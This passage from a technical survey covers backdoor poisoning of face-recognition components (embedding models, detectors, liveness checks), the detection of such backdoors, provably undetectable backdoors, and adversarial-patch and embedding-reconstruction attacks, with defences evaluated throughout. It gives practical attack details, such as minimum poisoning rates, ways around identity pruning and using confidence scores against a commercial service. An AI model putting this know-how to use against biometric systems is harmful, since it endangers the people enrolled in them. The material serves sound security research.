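The 71% overstates what the poisoned embedding model contributes. In the tests of tampered liveness checks, the embedding model was clean, yet MobileFaceNet matched 89.6% of pairs of different people when both carried the wave. Putting that figure into the formula gives 0.942 × 0.794 × 0.896, or about 67%, for a system with no backdoor. This is only a rough control, because the 89.6% comes from photos of spoofs instead of live faces. But it suggests that a wave strong enough to cover the face makes this network match different people even without tampering. The same calculation for the patch gives about 0.6%, so the backdoor does account for the 20% in that case.

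The match thresholds make the problem worse. The clean MobileFaceNet system accepted 3.7% of ordinary pairs of different people, which is far too many for a system that controls a door lock. Another embedding model, IR-SE-50, accepted 0.7%, and the differences between the attacks are clearer in its results. All the systems in this table use the MobileNetV1 detector, and the first row is a rough control.

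| Tampered model | Trigger | MobileFaceNet, AENet liveness check | MobileFaceNet, MobileNetV2 liveness check | IR-SE-50, AENet liveness check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (estimate) | Wave | 67% | 64% | 16% |
| Embedding model | Wave | 71.3% | 68.4% | 35.9% |
| Liveness check | Wave | 82.5% | 79.9% | 19.3% |
| Detector, fake face | Wave | 71.8% | 73.5% | 71.1% |
| Detector, rotated landmarks | Wave | 93.4% | 0.9% | 92.3% |
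| Embedding model | Small patch | 19.8% | 20.8% | 19.4% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 52.5% | 40.3% | 20.0% |
| Detector, fake face | Small patch | 32.5% | 1.9% | 31.8% |

### Why the detector can be the better target

With IR-SE-50 and AENet, tampering with the detector, which does not compare faces, raises the wave's survival rate from about 16% to 71% or 92%, while tampering with the embedding model raises it only to 36%.

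The fake-face attack works because the detector reports the trigger itself as a face, so the system crops the image to the trigger and computes its embedding. When an outsider arrives with the same trigger, the system compares two pictures of the same pattern, and any good embedding model will match them.

Rotated landmarks make the alignment code produce a crooked crop unlike any in the embedding model's training data, and the model tends to give all such crops similar embeddings. The effect is clearest with the small patch. A clean MobileFaceNet matched about 3% of strangers wearing the patch alone, and 83% when the landmarks were also rotated.

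But the 93.4% result depends heavily on the liveness check. AENet accepted 97.6% of the crooked faces with the wave, slightly more than it accepts of ordinary live faces, while MobileNetV2 accepted 1.6%. The attack's survival rate was between 0.7% and 1.6% in all ten configurations with MobileNetV2, so an operator who happened to choose that check could defeat it. The fake-face attack with the strong wave was less successful at its best but more consistent, with a survival rate between 68% and 84% in all 20 configurations.

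A system built around a FaceNet checkpoint also needs a face detector, which is often another downloaded file. These results are a good reason to care where that file came from, even if the FaceNet weights are authentic.

### How few poisoned photos are enough

Le Roux and colleagues also looked for the smallest share of poisoned photos that would plant the patch backdoor in MobileFaceNet. The attack succeeded in at least 99.5% of attempts on each of seven test collections when 0.05% of the training photos (one in 2,000) were poisoned, but in no more than 4.2% when the share was 0.01% (one in 10,000).

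They attribute the drop to training in batches, here of 1,024 photos. If too many batches pass without a poisoned photo, the network forgets the trigger. They put the minimum at about one poisoned photo per batch, but in their own results the backdoor still worked with one in every two batches and failed with one in every ten.

They trained on MS1M-V2, the cleaned-up version of MS-Celeb-1M. If the same shares applied to the collections behind the public FaceNet files, 0.05% would be about 227 of the CASIA-WebFace photos that Sandberg used and about 1,655 photos in VGGFace2. Both numbers are small for the whole collection, but if all those photos were filed under the name of someone with an average number of photos, the strangers' photos with the trigger would outnumber the genuine ones by more than four to one, and anyone who opened that folder would see the problem. Le Roux and colleagues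 recommend limiting the number of photos per person to keep an attacker from adding so many under one name.

Nothing shows that 0.05% is a general minimum. Chen and colleagues' pasted glasses worked in a closed-set recogniser at about 0.01%. Sandberg's batches held only 90 photos, and nobody has measured the minimum for a FaceNet trained his way.

### A sticky note in front of a camera

The researchers used a beige sticky note for a test with a real object. They took 20 photos of it held in a hand at different angles and pasted the cropped note into training photos. The MobileFaceNet they trained responded to the note 100% of the time in digital tests. They then placed this network after the MobileNetV1 detector and AENet, and photographed ten people holding the note, nine times over two days.

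The survival rate was about 70% for photos taken on the same day, based on just over 50 pairs of different people. It fell to about 20% when the two photos came from different days, which the team attributes to changes in lighting and other conditions. The lower figure matters more for this attack because an insider normally enrols well before an outsider turns up. Tries made minutes apart in the same light are hardly independent, so three of them can't be assumed to give the roughly 50% chance of success that three independent tries at 20% would.

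The backdoor also failed if a hand covered two or more sides of the note, if somebody drew a large circle on it, or if squeezing it made the light fall unevenly. The network seems to need clean edges and a large beige area.

Even so, 70% is well above the 20% that a digitally pasted patch achieved in the same kind of system. One possible reason is that the liveness check rejects fewer images with a real note, because the room's light falls on the note and the face alike. The trial did not measure each stage separately, so this is unconfirmed.

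The detector attacks gave mixed results when their triggers were printed and shown to a camera. The fake-face trigger worked reliably, with a survival rate above 95% when the insider and the outsider used the same pattern. The landmark-rotation attack had the highest digital score but was the least dependable in front of a camera. The landmarks flickered between their true and false positions, and the team did not calculate a survival rate.

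### Poisoning the liveness check without visible marks

Since the liveness check stops most patches, an attacker has a motive to tamper with it. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, tried this with poisoned photos that look normal. They chose one picture of a spoof, such as a face on a phone screen, and used a neural network to hide its features in photos of live people. The altered photos kept their correct label, "live". A model that trains on them may learn to treat the chosen spoof as live.

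The attack had a 100% success rate against two different liveness models on the SiW dataset, but its best result on OULU-NPU was 43.33%. These results required poisoning rates of 50% to 80%, so an attacker would need to be close to controlling the training data. Iwamatsu and colleagues describe the loss of ordinary accuracy as slight, but in one of the two 100% cases the average error rose from 12.68% to 19.06%. In the other it fell a little, from 2.56% to 1.98%.

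The tests covered only the liveness models, with one chosen spoof for each collection. In a complete system, this attack might not need an insider. If the chosen spoof showed an enrolled person's face and passed the liveness check, an untampered embedding model would match it to that person.

Le Roux and colleagues never combined two tampered models in one system, which may be the most important gap in their results. A backdoored MobileNetV2 liveness check accepted 73.6% of spoofs with a small patch, whereas a clean one accepted 21.4% of live faces with a similar patch. If an attacker supplied both the backdoored check and a poisoned MobileFaceNet that responded to the same patch, the formula would give 0.990 × 0.736 × 0.982, or about 72%, instead of 21%. The attacker would have to compromise two files, which is harder unless the operator downloads both from the same place.

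Better liveness checks could shift the results in the opposite direction. Le Roux and colleagues used simple models that classify faces as "live" or "spoof", and they note that companies have private data and more advanced methods.

### A defence for people who train models

While training embedding models from scratch, Le Roux and colleagues found that the networks learned the poisoned identity faster than the clean ones, because a patch or wave is a simpler pattern than a face. Their defence, early identity pruning, uses this difference. The training program tracks how well the network recognises each person and, after every 500 batches, deletes the best-recognised person from the training set, until it has deleted ten people.

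In tests with five network designs, this pruning removed the poisoned identity early. The networks then stopped responding to the trigger, and the attack success rate fell to zero by batch 3,000. The pruning also removed the clean photos of nine other people from a collection of thousands, but the finished models performed about as well as normally trained ones. The team left triggers designed to evade defences for future work. An attacker who knew about the pruning might, for example, spread the poisoned photos over more than ten identities.

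Someone who only downloads weights cannot use this method, because it needs the training photos, their labels and a record of which identities the network learned first, none of which are in a finished checkpoint. The uploader could run it, but an uploader who planted the backdoor has no reason to. Fine-tuning the downloaded model with pruning switched on would not repeat the experiment, because the network has already learned the trigger and the poisoned photos are no longer there to delete. Le Roux and colleagues also suggest model pairing, in which a second embedding model runs beside the first. A downloader could at least try this.

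## Attempts to detect a tampered face model

Someone who has only downloaded a checkpoint can examine its weights, run it on photos and compare its embeddings with another model's, but can't clean up its training data. Researchers have tried all three approaches on face models. In 2022, one method perfectly separated clean FaceNets from backdoored ones. Two years later, its inventor let the training change more of the network, and the method did little better than guessing.

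### Looking for unusual weights

Even without tampering, training a network repeatedly gives slightly different weights each time. Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, reasoned that an inspector could train many clean copies of a network, measure how much their weights vary, and distrust a file whose weights fall outside that range. The inspector doesn't need to have an example of a backdoor or guess the trigger.

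The study fine-tuned the public CASIA-WebFace weights in Esler's port on the same collection, using a different random 70% of the photos each time, to produce 30 clean networks and 22 backdoored ones. Training changed only the last linear layer, which produces the embedding, and the normalisation step after it. Each backdoor was one-to-one, pairing a randomly chosen impostor with a randomly chosen victim, and used a digital trigger such as a white square, a checkerboard or a flower.

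The last layer is a table of 512 rows and 1,792 columns that turns 1,792 features into the 512-number embedding. Unnervik and Marcel collected the columns of 18 clean networks and treated each column as a point in 512-dimensional space. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points vary most. The first 76 directions accounted for 95% of the variation, so the researchers could describe each column with 76 numbers instead of 512.

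To these points they fitted a Gaussian mixture, which describes a cloud of points as a sum of bell-shaped clusters. If cluster i has centre μᵢ, spread Σᵢ and share ωᵢ of the points, a network's score is in effect

score = Σⱼ log( Σᵢ ωᵢ N(xⱼ; μᵢ, Σᵢ) )

where xⱼ is the network's j-th column after the reduction and N is the height of the bell curve at that point. A column far from every cluster lowers the score sharply. The inspector picks a threshold and treats any network that scores below it as backdoored. Unnervik and Marcel also ran the whole procedure on the rows instead of the columns.

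Either way, all 12 held-out clean networks scored higher than the 22 backdoored ones. The usual measure, AUC (area under the curve), was therefore 1.0. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random clean network as more normal than a random backdoored one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

### How far the perfect result goes

Twelve clean networks is a small sample, since a detector that wrongly flags one clean network in five would still clear all 12 about 7% of the time. Unnervik and Marcel also had too few networks to set some aside for choosing a threshold, so they did not fix one in advance. The AUC shows that a suitable threshold existed for these networks, but a real inspector has to choose one from clean networks alone, before scoring the suspect file. Unnervik and Marcel also gave the impostor's and victim's photos extra weight in training. A clean network has no impostor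 or victim, so the detector may have responded partly to this difference in weighting.

A bigger reservation is that all the networks shared a starting point. The mixture fitted best with 1,792 clusters, exactly one for each column, which works out to one point per cluster from each of the 18 networks. Unnervik and Marcel interpreted this as evidence that separate training runs converge on similar weights. A simpler explanation is that the columns started out identical across networks and a short fine-tuning moved each one only slightly. If so, detection is fairly easy, because it only requires checking whether a column has moved away from where the 18 untampered runs left it.

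Networks that start from different random weights don't have their hidden units in the same order. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so training without tampering can produce any order. The method ignores the order of the columns, but the order of the 512 numbers within each column is also arbitrary.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government research programme TrojAI, gives figures for a different weight-based detector that support the same conclusion. On image classifiers that mostly began from shared pretrained weights, its AUC was between 0.96 and 1.0. On four sets of classifiers that began from random weights, it was 0.44, 0.54, 0.71 and 1.0. Sorting the weights in each layer by size, which discards their positions, raised the three low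 figures to between 0.87 and 1.0 but lowered two of the high ones to about 0.8. The groups also differ in their tasks and backdoors, so the comparison is rough.

The 2022 method therefore works best when an uploader offers a fine-tuned FaceNet and truthfully states which weights and photos he started from. The inspector can then repeat that fine-tuning a few dozen times without tampering. To check Sandberg's own VGGFace2 file, an inspector would have to train the reference networks from scratch. At Sandberg's 30 hours per run, training 18 networks would take about three weeks on one graphics card, and they might not match his file even if it is clean.

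In his doctoral thesis, *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, Unnervik (2024) tested the method under harder conditions. This time the fine-tuning also changed the last convolutional layer, just before the embedding layer, and used the ArcFace loss. He trained 193 clean networks, 135 to fit the mixture and 58 to test it. He also trained 60 backdoored networks and kept the 18 that reached at least 80% on each of ordinary accuracy, recognition of the impostor without the trigger, and attack success.

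The AUC on the embedding layer, previously perfect, fell to 0.55 for the columns and 0.57 for the rows. The convolutional layer did best, at 0.78. Unnervik suspects that a backdoor's effects spread out when training can change more layers. He also wonders whether the principal component step discards the directions in which backdoored networks differ. But he changed the loss function as well, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the extra layer.

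An attacker chooses which layers to train, so the later result better reflects what an inspector would face. An attacker may also skip training and edit the weights directly. Neither study tested this method, known as weight surgery, and the rank check detects only its simplest form.

Reese and colleagues also describe a test that can work without reference networks. In a classifier with an all-to-one backdoor, the last layer tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights in the target's row, so an inspector can sum each row and look for an outlier. These sums can be computed for Esler's files, which include a last layer with one row per training identity. However, the test relies on the features that feed this layer never being negative, and FaceNet's 512 numbers can be. It would also find only backdoors whose target is someone in the training set.

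### Comparing two models

Model pairing, the other defence that Le Roux and colleagues suggest, leaves the weights alone and watches the model's behaviour in use. If a backdoor makes one model mistake Alice for Bob, a model from an unrelated supplier should still recognise Alice, and the disagreement is a warning. Embeddings from separately trained networks are not directly comparable, so Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, first translate one model's embedding into the other's space:

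t = We + c

Here e is the embedding from one model, the "probe", and t is its translation. Training adjusts the matrix W and the list of numbers c so that t points in the same direction as r, the other model's embedding of the same photo. This other model is called the "reference". The cosine between t and r then measures how closely the two models agree on a new photo. Earlier research had found that such a linear map approximates one face model's embeddings from another's surprisingly well. About 13,000 unlabelled portraits were enough to train the map, which took only seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

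The team paired FaceNets trained on CASIA-WebFace with each other and with a small ready-made model from InsightFace. They used two backdoor triggers, a large checkerboard on the cheek and a small white square in the middle of the face. Across all training runs, the attack success rate averaged 98.74% with the checkerboard and 39.35% with the square, though the square's results varied widely between runs. They tested the detector only on networks that scored at least 80% on the attack and on three measures of ordinary accuracy. Of these, 23 networks had the checkerboard backdoor and six had the square.

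An operator has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate before flagging a photo. Unnervik and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged 5%, 1% or 0.1% of clean photos, then counted the triggered photos that each one missed. Where they tested both directions of translation, the table gives the average.

| Backdoored FaceNet paired with | Trigger | Missed when 5% of clean photos are flagged | Missed at 1% | Missed at 0.1% |
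|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean FaceNet | Checkerboard | 0.0% | 1.1% | 28.9% |
| Clean FaceNet | Small square | 4.3% | 12.2% | 42.2% |
| InsightFace model | Checkerboard | 7.4% | 43.0% | 83.4% |
| InsightFace model | Small square | 5.7% | 32.8% | 78.6% |
| Another backdoored FaceNet | Checkerboard | 2.0% | 31.2% | 76.5% |
| Another backdoored FaceNet | Small square | 3.6% | 12.2% | 42.9% |

At the 5% setting, no combination missed more than 12.78% of triggered photos. At 1%, the ten combinations missed 22.13% on average, and the worst missed nearly half. At 0.1%, half of the combinations missed more than 75%.

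A busy checkpoint would struggle with any of these settings. Suppose 20,000 travellers pass through in a day, with one photo each. The 5% setting would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. If one impostor came through that day, each alarm would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of being about him. An officer could still catch him by comparing each flagged face with the passport, but that would mean about 1,000 manual checks a day. The 0.1% setting would cut the false alarms to about 20 but, with the InsightFace model as partner, would let through about four in five impostors.

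The false alarm rates come from ordinary portraits, and travellers with something on their faces would probably trigger more false alarms. When neither model in a pair had a backdoor, the 5% setting flagged between 13% and 31% of photos with one of the two patterns on the face. An alarm is therefore weak evidence of tampering, since it may only mean that the two networks process a partly covered face differently.

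### What a second model can miss

Pairing works better when the two models are similar, but they also need to be independent. A clean FaceNet worked much better as the second model than the InsightFace model did, presumably because the outputs of similar networks differ less on ordinary photos, which makes a real disagreement easier to detect. However, so many FaceNet files descend from Sandberg's that two downloaded from different sites may share an ancestor. Both would then carry any backdoor that was already in it, and comparing them would not reveal it.

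Unnervik and colleagues expect their method to work best against the most successful backdoors, because a perfect backdoor gives the impostor exactly the victim's embedding, which produces the largest disagreement. This reasoning makes sense for backdoors learned in training but is less convincing for weight surgery, which they did not test.

Weight surgery is a linear operation, so a linear translator can learn to imitate it. If the tampered FaceNet is the reference, its embeddings all lack one direction, and the best translation from a clean model drops that direction too. After enough training, the translated embeddings would match the tampered model's even on photos of the hidden person. If the tampered model is the probe, the translator can't restore the missing direction. For a hidden person whose embeddings have a component of 0.78 along that direction, the cosine would fall from 1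 to about 0.6 even if the translation were otherwise perfect. For two merged people it would fall only to about 0.8, which might be too small a drop to raise an alarm. An operator who uses pairing should probably translate both ways.

At a passport gate, it may be simpler to run two complete recognisers and require both to accept the traveller. A watchlist camera would instead need to raise an alarm if either recogniser finds a match. Neither setup needs a translator, but the two recognisers' ordinary errors add up.

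However the operator combines them, running two models takes more computation than running one, and the operator can't tell from a disagreement which model is at fault. The method also detects a backdoor only when somebody uses it. Unnervik writes in his thesis that it "can never guarantee that a model is backdoor-free".

### Reconstructing the trigger

An inspector who doesn't want to wait for an attacker can try to reconstruct the trigger, a method called trigger inversion. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* adapts this to objects that people wear. For each possible answer y, the program finds the pattern v that minimises

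average over clean photos x of [ loss(f(x + v), y) ] + λ₁ · TV(v) + λ₂ · ‖v‖₁

The loss is small when the network f classifies the altered photos as person y. TV, the total variation, penalises patterns with many edges, and the last term penalises patterns that cover much of the picture. The λs set the strength of the two penalties.

The result is usually a coloured smudge that nobody could wear. The program therefore compares it with pictures of 50 accessories, including sunglasses, hats, masks and false moustaches, and finds the position and size that make each one look most like the smudge. It then pastes the accessories onto test photos at those positions and sizes and ranks them by how often they fool the network.

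The researchers planted one trigger in each of 50 closed-set networks. The program's top five suggestions included an object of the right type and colour 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search that tried every object in many positions. When the researchers added 101 irrelevant objects to the collection, the rates fell to 68% and 38%. Triggers that combined two objects, such as a hat and a bow tie, were much harder to find. The program identified the right pair in 20% of cases and brute force in none, although the pairs the program suggested still fooled the networks 89% of the time on average.

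All of those networks had a backdoor, so the 74% measures how well the method describes a trigger that is already known to exist. The researchers tested detection on only ten clean and ten poisoned networks. The AUC was 0.817, and at the threshold that caught 94% of the poisoned networks, the method also flagged half of the clean ones. The researchers argue that the flagged clean networks contained accidental backdoors, which may be true. That explanation doesn't help a user decide whether to install a file, because discarding every flagged file would still mean discarding half of the clean ones.

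The search also has to run once for every name the network can output. The VGGFace2 file would need 8,631 searches, which would cover only the people it was trained on. If the backdoor is one-to-one, the inspector may have to try every pair of impostor and victim, or about 74 million combinations. A bare embedding model has no list of names to search. An operator could instead look for a pattern that pulls strangers towards each enrolled person's embedding, but the researchers didn't test this, and weight surgery uses no such pattern.

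### Screening the photos instead

*From Detection to Correction* looks for triggers in the photos instead of checking the face model. The researchers gave each photo to five general-purpose AI models that can describe images, from xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and asked about stickers, odd make-up, digitally inserted glasses and other signs of editing. They rejected the photo if at least three models flagged something suspicious.

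The test used 100 photos from PubFig, a collection of celebrity pictures, and 100 from LFW. The vote caught all 27 poisoned photos. It also flagged five of the 90 clean photos in PubFig (5.56%) and one of the 83 in LFW (1.20%). It is not clear that voting explains these results, since GPT-4.1, one of the two OpenAI models, made no mistakes on either set on its own. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged almost half of the clean PubFig photos and missed three of the ten poisoned ones. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better.

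In these tests, software had added the triggers to the photos. A photo of someone wearing real sunglasses would show no signs of editing. If the prompt treats all glasses and lipstick as suspicious, the system will reject many ordinary people, but otherwise it will miss real accessories worn as triggers. An operator who uses commercial models would also have to send every traveller's photo to several outside companies. The screening never examines the weights, so it can't show whether the downloaded file is sound.

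The other half of the method "corrects" a suspicious photo by adjusting its pixels until a classifier gives the right name. The reported 100% success rate means little for a checkpoint, because the correction requires the person's true name and a classifier trained only on clean data, and an operator who had both would not need to correct the photo.

### Backdoors that provably escape detection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some models, even improved tests could not find every backdoor, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In the paper's definition, the attacker keeps a secret key that lets him change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish the tampered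 model from an honestly trained one.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from inspectors who can run the model but not look inside it. The method uses digital signatures, short codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a component that reads one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the normal answer. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input with a valid signature, so no amount of testing on photos will reveal the backdoor. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography already depends on the existence of these one-way functions.

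An inspector who reads the file may notice the added component but can't find an input that activates it. Fine-tuning may not remove the component either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that further training by the standard method leaves its weights unchanged. A user would probably find it odd, though, that fine-tuning had no effect.

Their stronger result concerns inspectors who have everything, including the weights and the training data. It covers two simple kinds of network. One of them computes

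h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

where x is the input. The lists gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the wᵢ. An honest trainer draws the gᵢ from an ordinary bell curve. The attacker draws them so that, for his secret key k, each product gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then moves every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign and so does the answer.

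To anyone without k, these gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a program able to tell the difference could also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which newer encryption methods rely. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so even a proof of correct training would not rule out the backdoor. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of a more common type relies on a different problem being hard to solve.

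Neither of those designs resembles FaceNet, which has many layers, trains all of them and outputs an embedding instead of a yes or no. Goldwasser and colleagues call the stronger result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive if training later changed the random part. They do not prove that a backdoor in a FaceNet checkpoint must be undetectable to someone who has the weights, so for face models their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" goes further than their proofs.

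The signature method comes closer, because a complete verification system that takes two photos and answers "match" or "no match" is a classifier. But a signature depends on exact input values, which a camera would alter, so the attack suits someone who uploads an image file better than someone who stands at a gate. Error-correcting codes could make it tolerate some noise. The extra component also has to fit into the file, and because the FaceNet design is public, a checkpoint that needs additional layers or code to run would stand out.

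The theorems show that passing tests, however many, cannot establish that a model is trustworthy. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest looking for ways to neutralize backdoors without finding them. For example, a system can add random noise to the input several times and average the answers. This removes the effect of any change to the input that is smaller than the noise, but it does not protect against weight surgery.

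### What TrojAI concluded

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran the TrojAI programme from 2020 to find out whether an inspector could detect backdoors in finished models without controlling their training. Someone who downloads a FaceNet file is in the same position. Competing teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen.

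Reese and colleagues report that the teams settled on the same two approaches as the face researchers, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when the inspector had reference models to learn from. Trigger inversion took far more computing but was arguably more successful. Its best AUC in each of the five image-classification rounds was between 0.86 and 0.93. A detector at that level might catch 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones. If one file in a thousand on a model-sharing site had a backdoor, it would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real one.

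A detector's success in one round did not reliably predict its success in the next. One detector that examined model weights had an AUC of 0.96 on a set of object-detection models but 0.52 on a later set, where trigger inversion reached 0.93. Many detectors were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the models they examined. Clean models also had "natural" trojans, accidental shortcuts that a suitable pattern can exploit like a planted backdoor, and these caused many of the false alarms. The clean face networks that trigger reconstruction flagged may contain such shortcuts.

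The rounds in the report's results tables cover image classification, object detection, language, game-like tasks and computer security. None is labelled as face recognition, so the programme's evidence about FaceNet is indirect. It probably overstates how well a FaceNet user could detect tampering, because the user has no collection of known clean and backdoored FaceNets to tune a detector on, and the model may have no list of output classes to search through.

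Removing a backdoor after finding it is also an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. The methods the teams tried can weaken a backdoor, but the defender can't be certain that nothing is left. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine detection with careful choice of data sources, checks on a model's provenance, filtering of inputs and continuous monitoring once the model is in use.

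## Attacks that use unaltered open weights

Publishing a FaceNet file would help attackers even if an inspector could prove that the file was clean, because they can practise on their own copy before attacking a real system.

### How the weights guide an attack

An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has altered, often very slightly, to change a network's output. Suppose an attacker wants his own photo to match a victim's. He needs to raise the cosine between the two embeddings above the system's threshold. With the weights, he can calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each pixel value in his photo, how fast the cosine rises or falls as that value changes. If gᵢ is the entry for pixel value i and he changes that value by δᵢ, then

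change in cosine ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

A colour photo 160 pixels square has 76,800 pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. If changing one value by one step moves the cosine by a millionth, then moving every value eight steps in the direction that raises the cosine adds 76,800 × 8 × 0.000001, or about 0.61, which is enough to make two strangers match. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the cosine by about 0.002. The formula holds only for small changes, so these figures are rough. An attacker who wants to avoid being recognised instead lowers the cosine between the new photo and earlier photos of himself.

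Adversarial face images are very effective against the network whose weights the attacker has. The method in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) succeeded every time on the models used to craft the images. Without any weights, an attacker has to submit photos to the target and learn from the results. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attacks of this kind that needed between 4,000 and 300,000 submissions, which a commercial service would probably limit or notice.

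### Transfer to other systems

The weights of a commercial system are normally secret, so the attacker alters a picture to fool an open model and hopes that it also fools the target. This sometimes works because networks trained on similar photos rely on similar features. An attacker can also wear the altered pixels. Sharif, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Reiter attacked face recognisers with printed glasses in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), which newer work such as *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) still cites.

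Patches crafted on FaceNet alone rarely work on commercial systems. In *SAP-DIFF* (2025), they succeeded in 3.5% of attempts on Face++, 6% on iFLYTEK and none on Aliyun. Crafting them on several models together raised the Face++ rate considerably, perhaps because one of those models resembles the service's own network. Success rates also vary widely between open models. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* tests a patch meant to make any wearer match one enrolled person. The patch was crafted on a small network called MobileFace. It worked in 82% to 97% of attempts on MobileFace itself, depending on the photo collection, and in 0.2% to 85% of attempts on five other open models.

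Attacks that hide a person's identity transfer more easily to other models. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch tuned on ArcFace and tested on ten people. ArcFace misidentified the wearers in 63.4% of video frames indoors and 65.5% outdoors. FaceNet, which was not used in the tuning, misidentified them in 92.0% of frames indoors and 96.0% outdoors. It still recognized them in 4% to 8% of frames, which could be enough to identify a wearer on video.

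FaceNet is harder to fool when the altered photo has to match a particular stranger. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 such attacks on four networks. All 19 succeeded least often on FaceNet, with rates from 1.4% to 65.5%, while the best rate on MobileFace was 97.5%. Moving an embedding away from one point is easier than moving it to a specific other point, which may explain much of the difference from the printed-patch results.

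### An open model and a hundred scores

An attacker succeeds much more often if the target system also returns a little feedback. Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-recognition service, returns a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each pair of faces, and Amazon recommends a threshold of 99 for police use. Kim and colleagues attacked it using an open ArcFace model from InsightFace and 100 scores per victim. For 92.8% of the LFW photos they enrolled, they produced a face that Rekognition accepted at that threshold, compared with 0.33% when they reran the earlier attack they had built on.

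Each score shows how similar the enrolled face is to a photo that the attacker already has. If xᵢ is the open model's embedding of his i-th photo, and y is the embedding that the open model would give the enrolled face, then

scoreᵢ ≈ xᵢ · y

after a conversion from Amazon's scale to cosines. A hundred such equations fix y in 100 of its 512 dimensions, rather as distances from known landmarks fix a point on a map. A second network then draws a face with roughly that embedding. The attack depends on an agreement between separately trained networks. Their embeddings are not directly comparable, but if one network places two faces close together, others usually do too.

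One hundred dimensions out of 512 can be enough for a match because faces vary much more in some directions than in others. With the best choice of directions and no other errors, Kim and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.64 between the partial embedding and the true one, which means that the 100 directions captured about 41% of the embedding's squared length. The ArcFace model's threshold for a false match rate of one in a million is about 0.54. If faces filled the space evenly, 100 directions would capture only about 20% of the squared length, and the cosine would be 0.44. The uneven use of the space makes newer models harder targets for weight surgery but seems to make them easier targets here.

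The attack also worked better on models whose training data was related to the stand-in model's. At a false match rate of one in a million, it succeeded against 89% and 85% of enrolled faces on two open models trained on photos from the same family of collections as the stand-in. It succeeded against 33% on a third model, which had different training data, design and loss function.

Kim and colleagues sent image files straight to Amazon's service. They did not test printed faces, which a liveness check might reject. Many of the generated faces also look little like the victim, so a human guard might notice a mismatch that the software misses. An operator can withhold the scores used as feedback by returning only "match" or "no match", although an insider may still be able to see them.

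### Rebuilding a face from a stolen embedding

Many systems store embeddings instead of photos. A stolen database still puts people at risk, because an embedding contains enough information to generate a face that other recognisers accept as the same person.

Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, used a public image generator that turns embeddings from one particular open model into matching portraits. They trained a small network to convert embeddings from other models into the form the generator requires. Without this conversion, four public face models matched the portraits to the original person only 6% to 8% of the time on average. Conversion raised the average to 83.7% for embeddings from one source model and 77.2% for another. An earlier method by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel reached 72.7% and 66.0% in the same test.

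The thresholds in that test allowed one false match in a hundred, which is far too loose for a border gate. Attack success rates are also high at one false match in a thousand when the attacker has the target system's weights. Kim and colleagues list four such methods by Otroshi Shahreza and his co-workers, with success rates between 94.9% and 96.5%.

The theft is more useful to the attacker if the victim's system uses a widely shared model. To train the translator, the attacker needs many photos together with the embeddings that the victim's system would compute from them. He can compute as many as he wants if the model is a public FaceNet file that he can download, but he has to get them from the system itself if the model is private. For some models he doesn't need a translator. Yahn and colleagues used Arc2Face, a public generator that works directly from ArcFace embeddings, to make eight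 varied pictures of a person from a single photo.

The attacker may also be able to identify people in the stolen list without reconstructing their faces. With the same public file, he can compute embeddings from photos of named people on the web and look for matches in the list. A match would reveal that someone was enrolled at a clinic, for example, or on a watchlist. The operator can later change models and recompute the gallery, but the stolen copy remains usable because the people in it still have the same faces.

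Splitting each embedding between servers gives limited protection. When Han and colleagues used less than 30% of the numbers in each embedding, their portraits still fooled ArcFace 32.5% of the time. Scrambling the embeddings before storage worked better, but unevenly. With two scrambling methods, PolyProtect and SlerpFace, the attack's success rate fell below 16% on three of the four test models but stayed at 50% and 79% on MobileFace. With a third, MLP-Hash, it stayed above 54% on all four. The test put MLP-Hash at a disadvantage because the researchers gave everyone the same secret setting, while the method is designed to give each person a different one.

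### Was this person in the training data?

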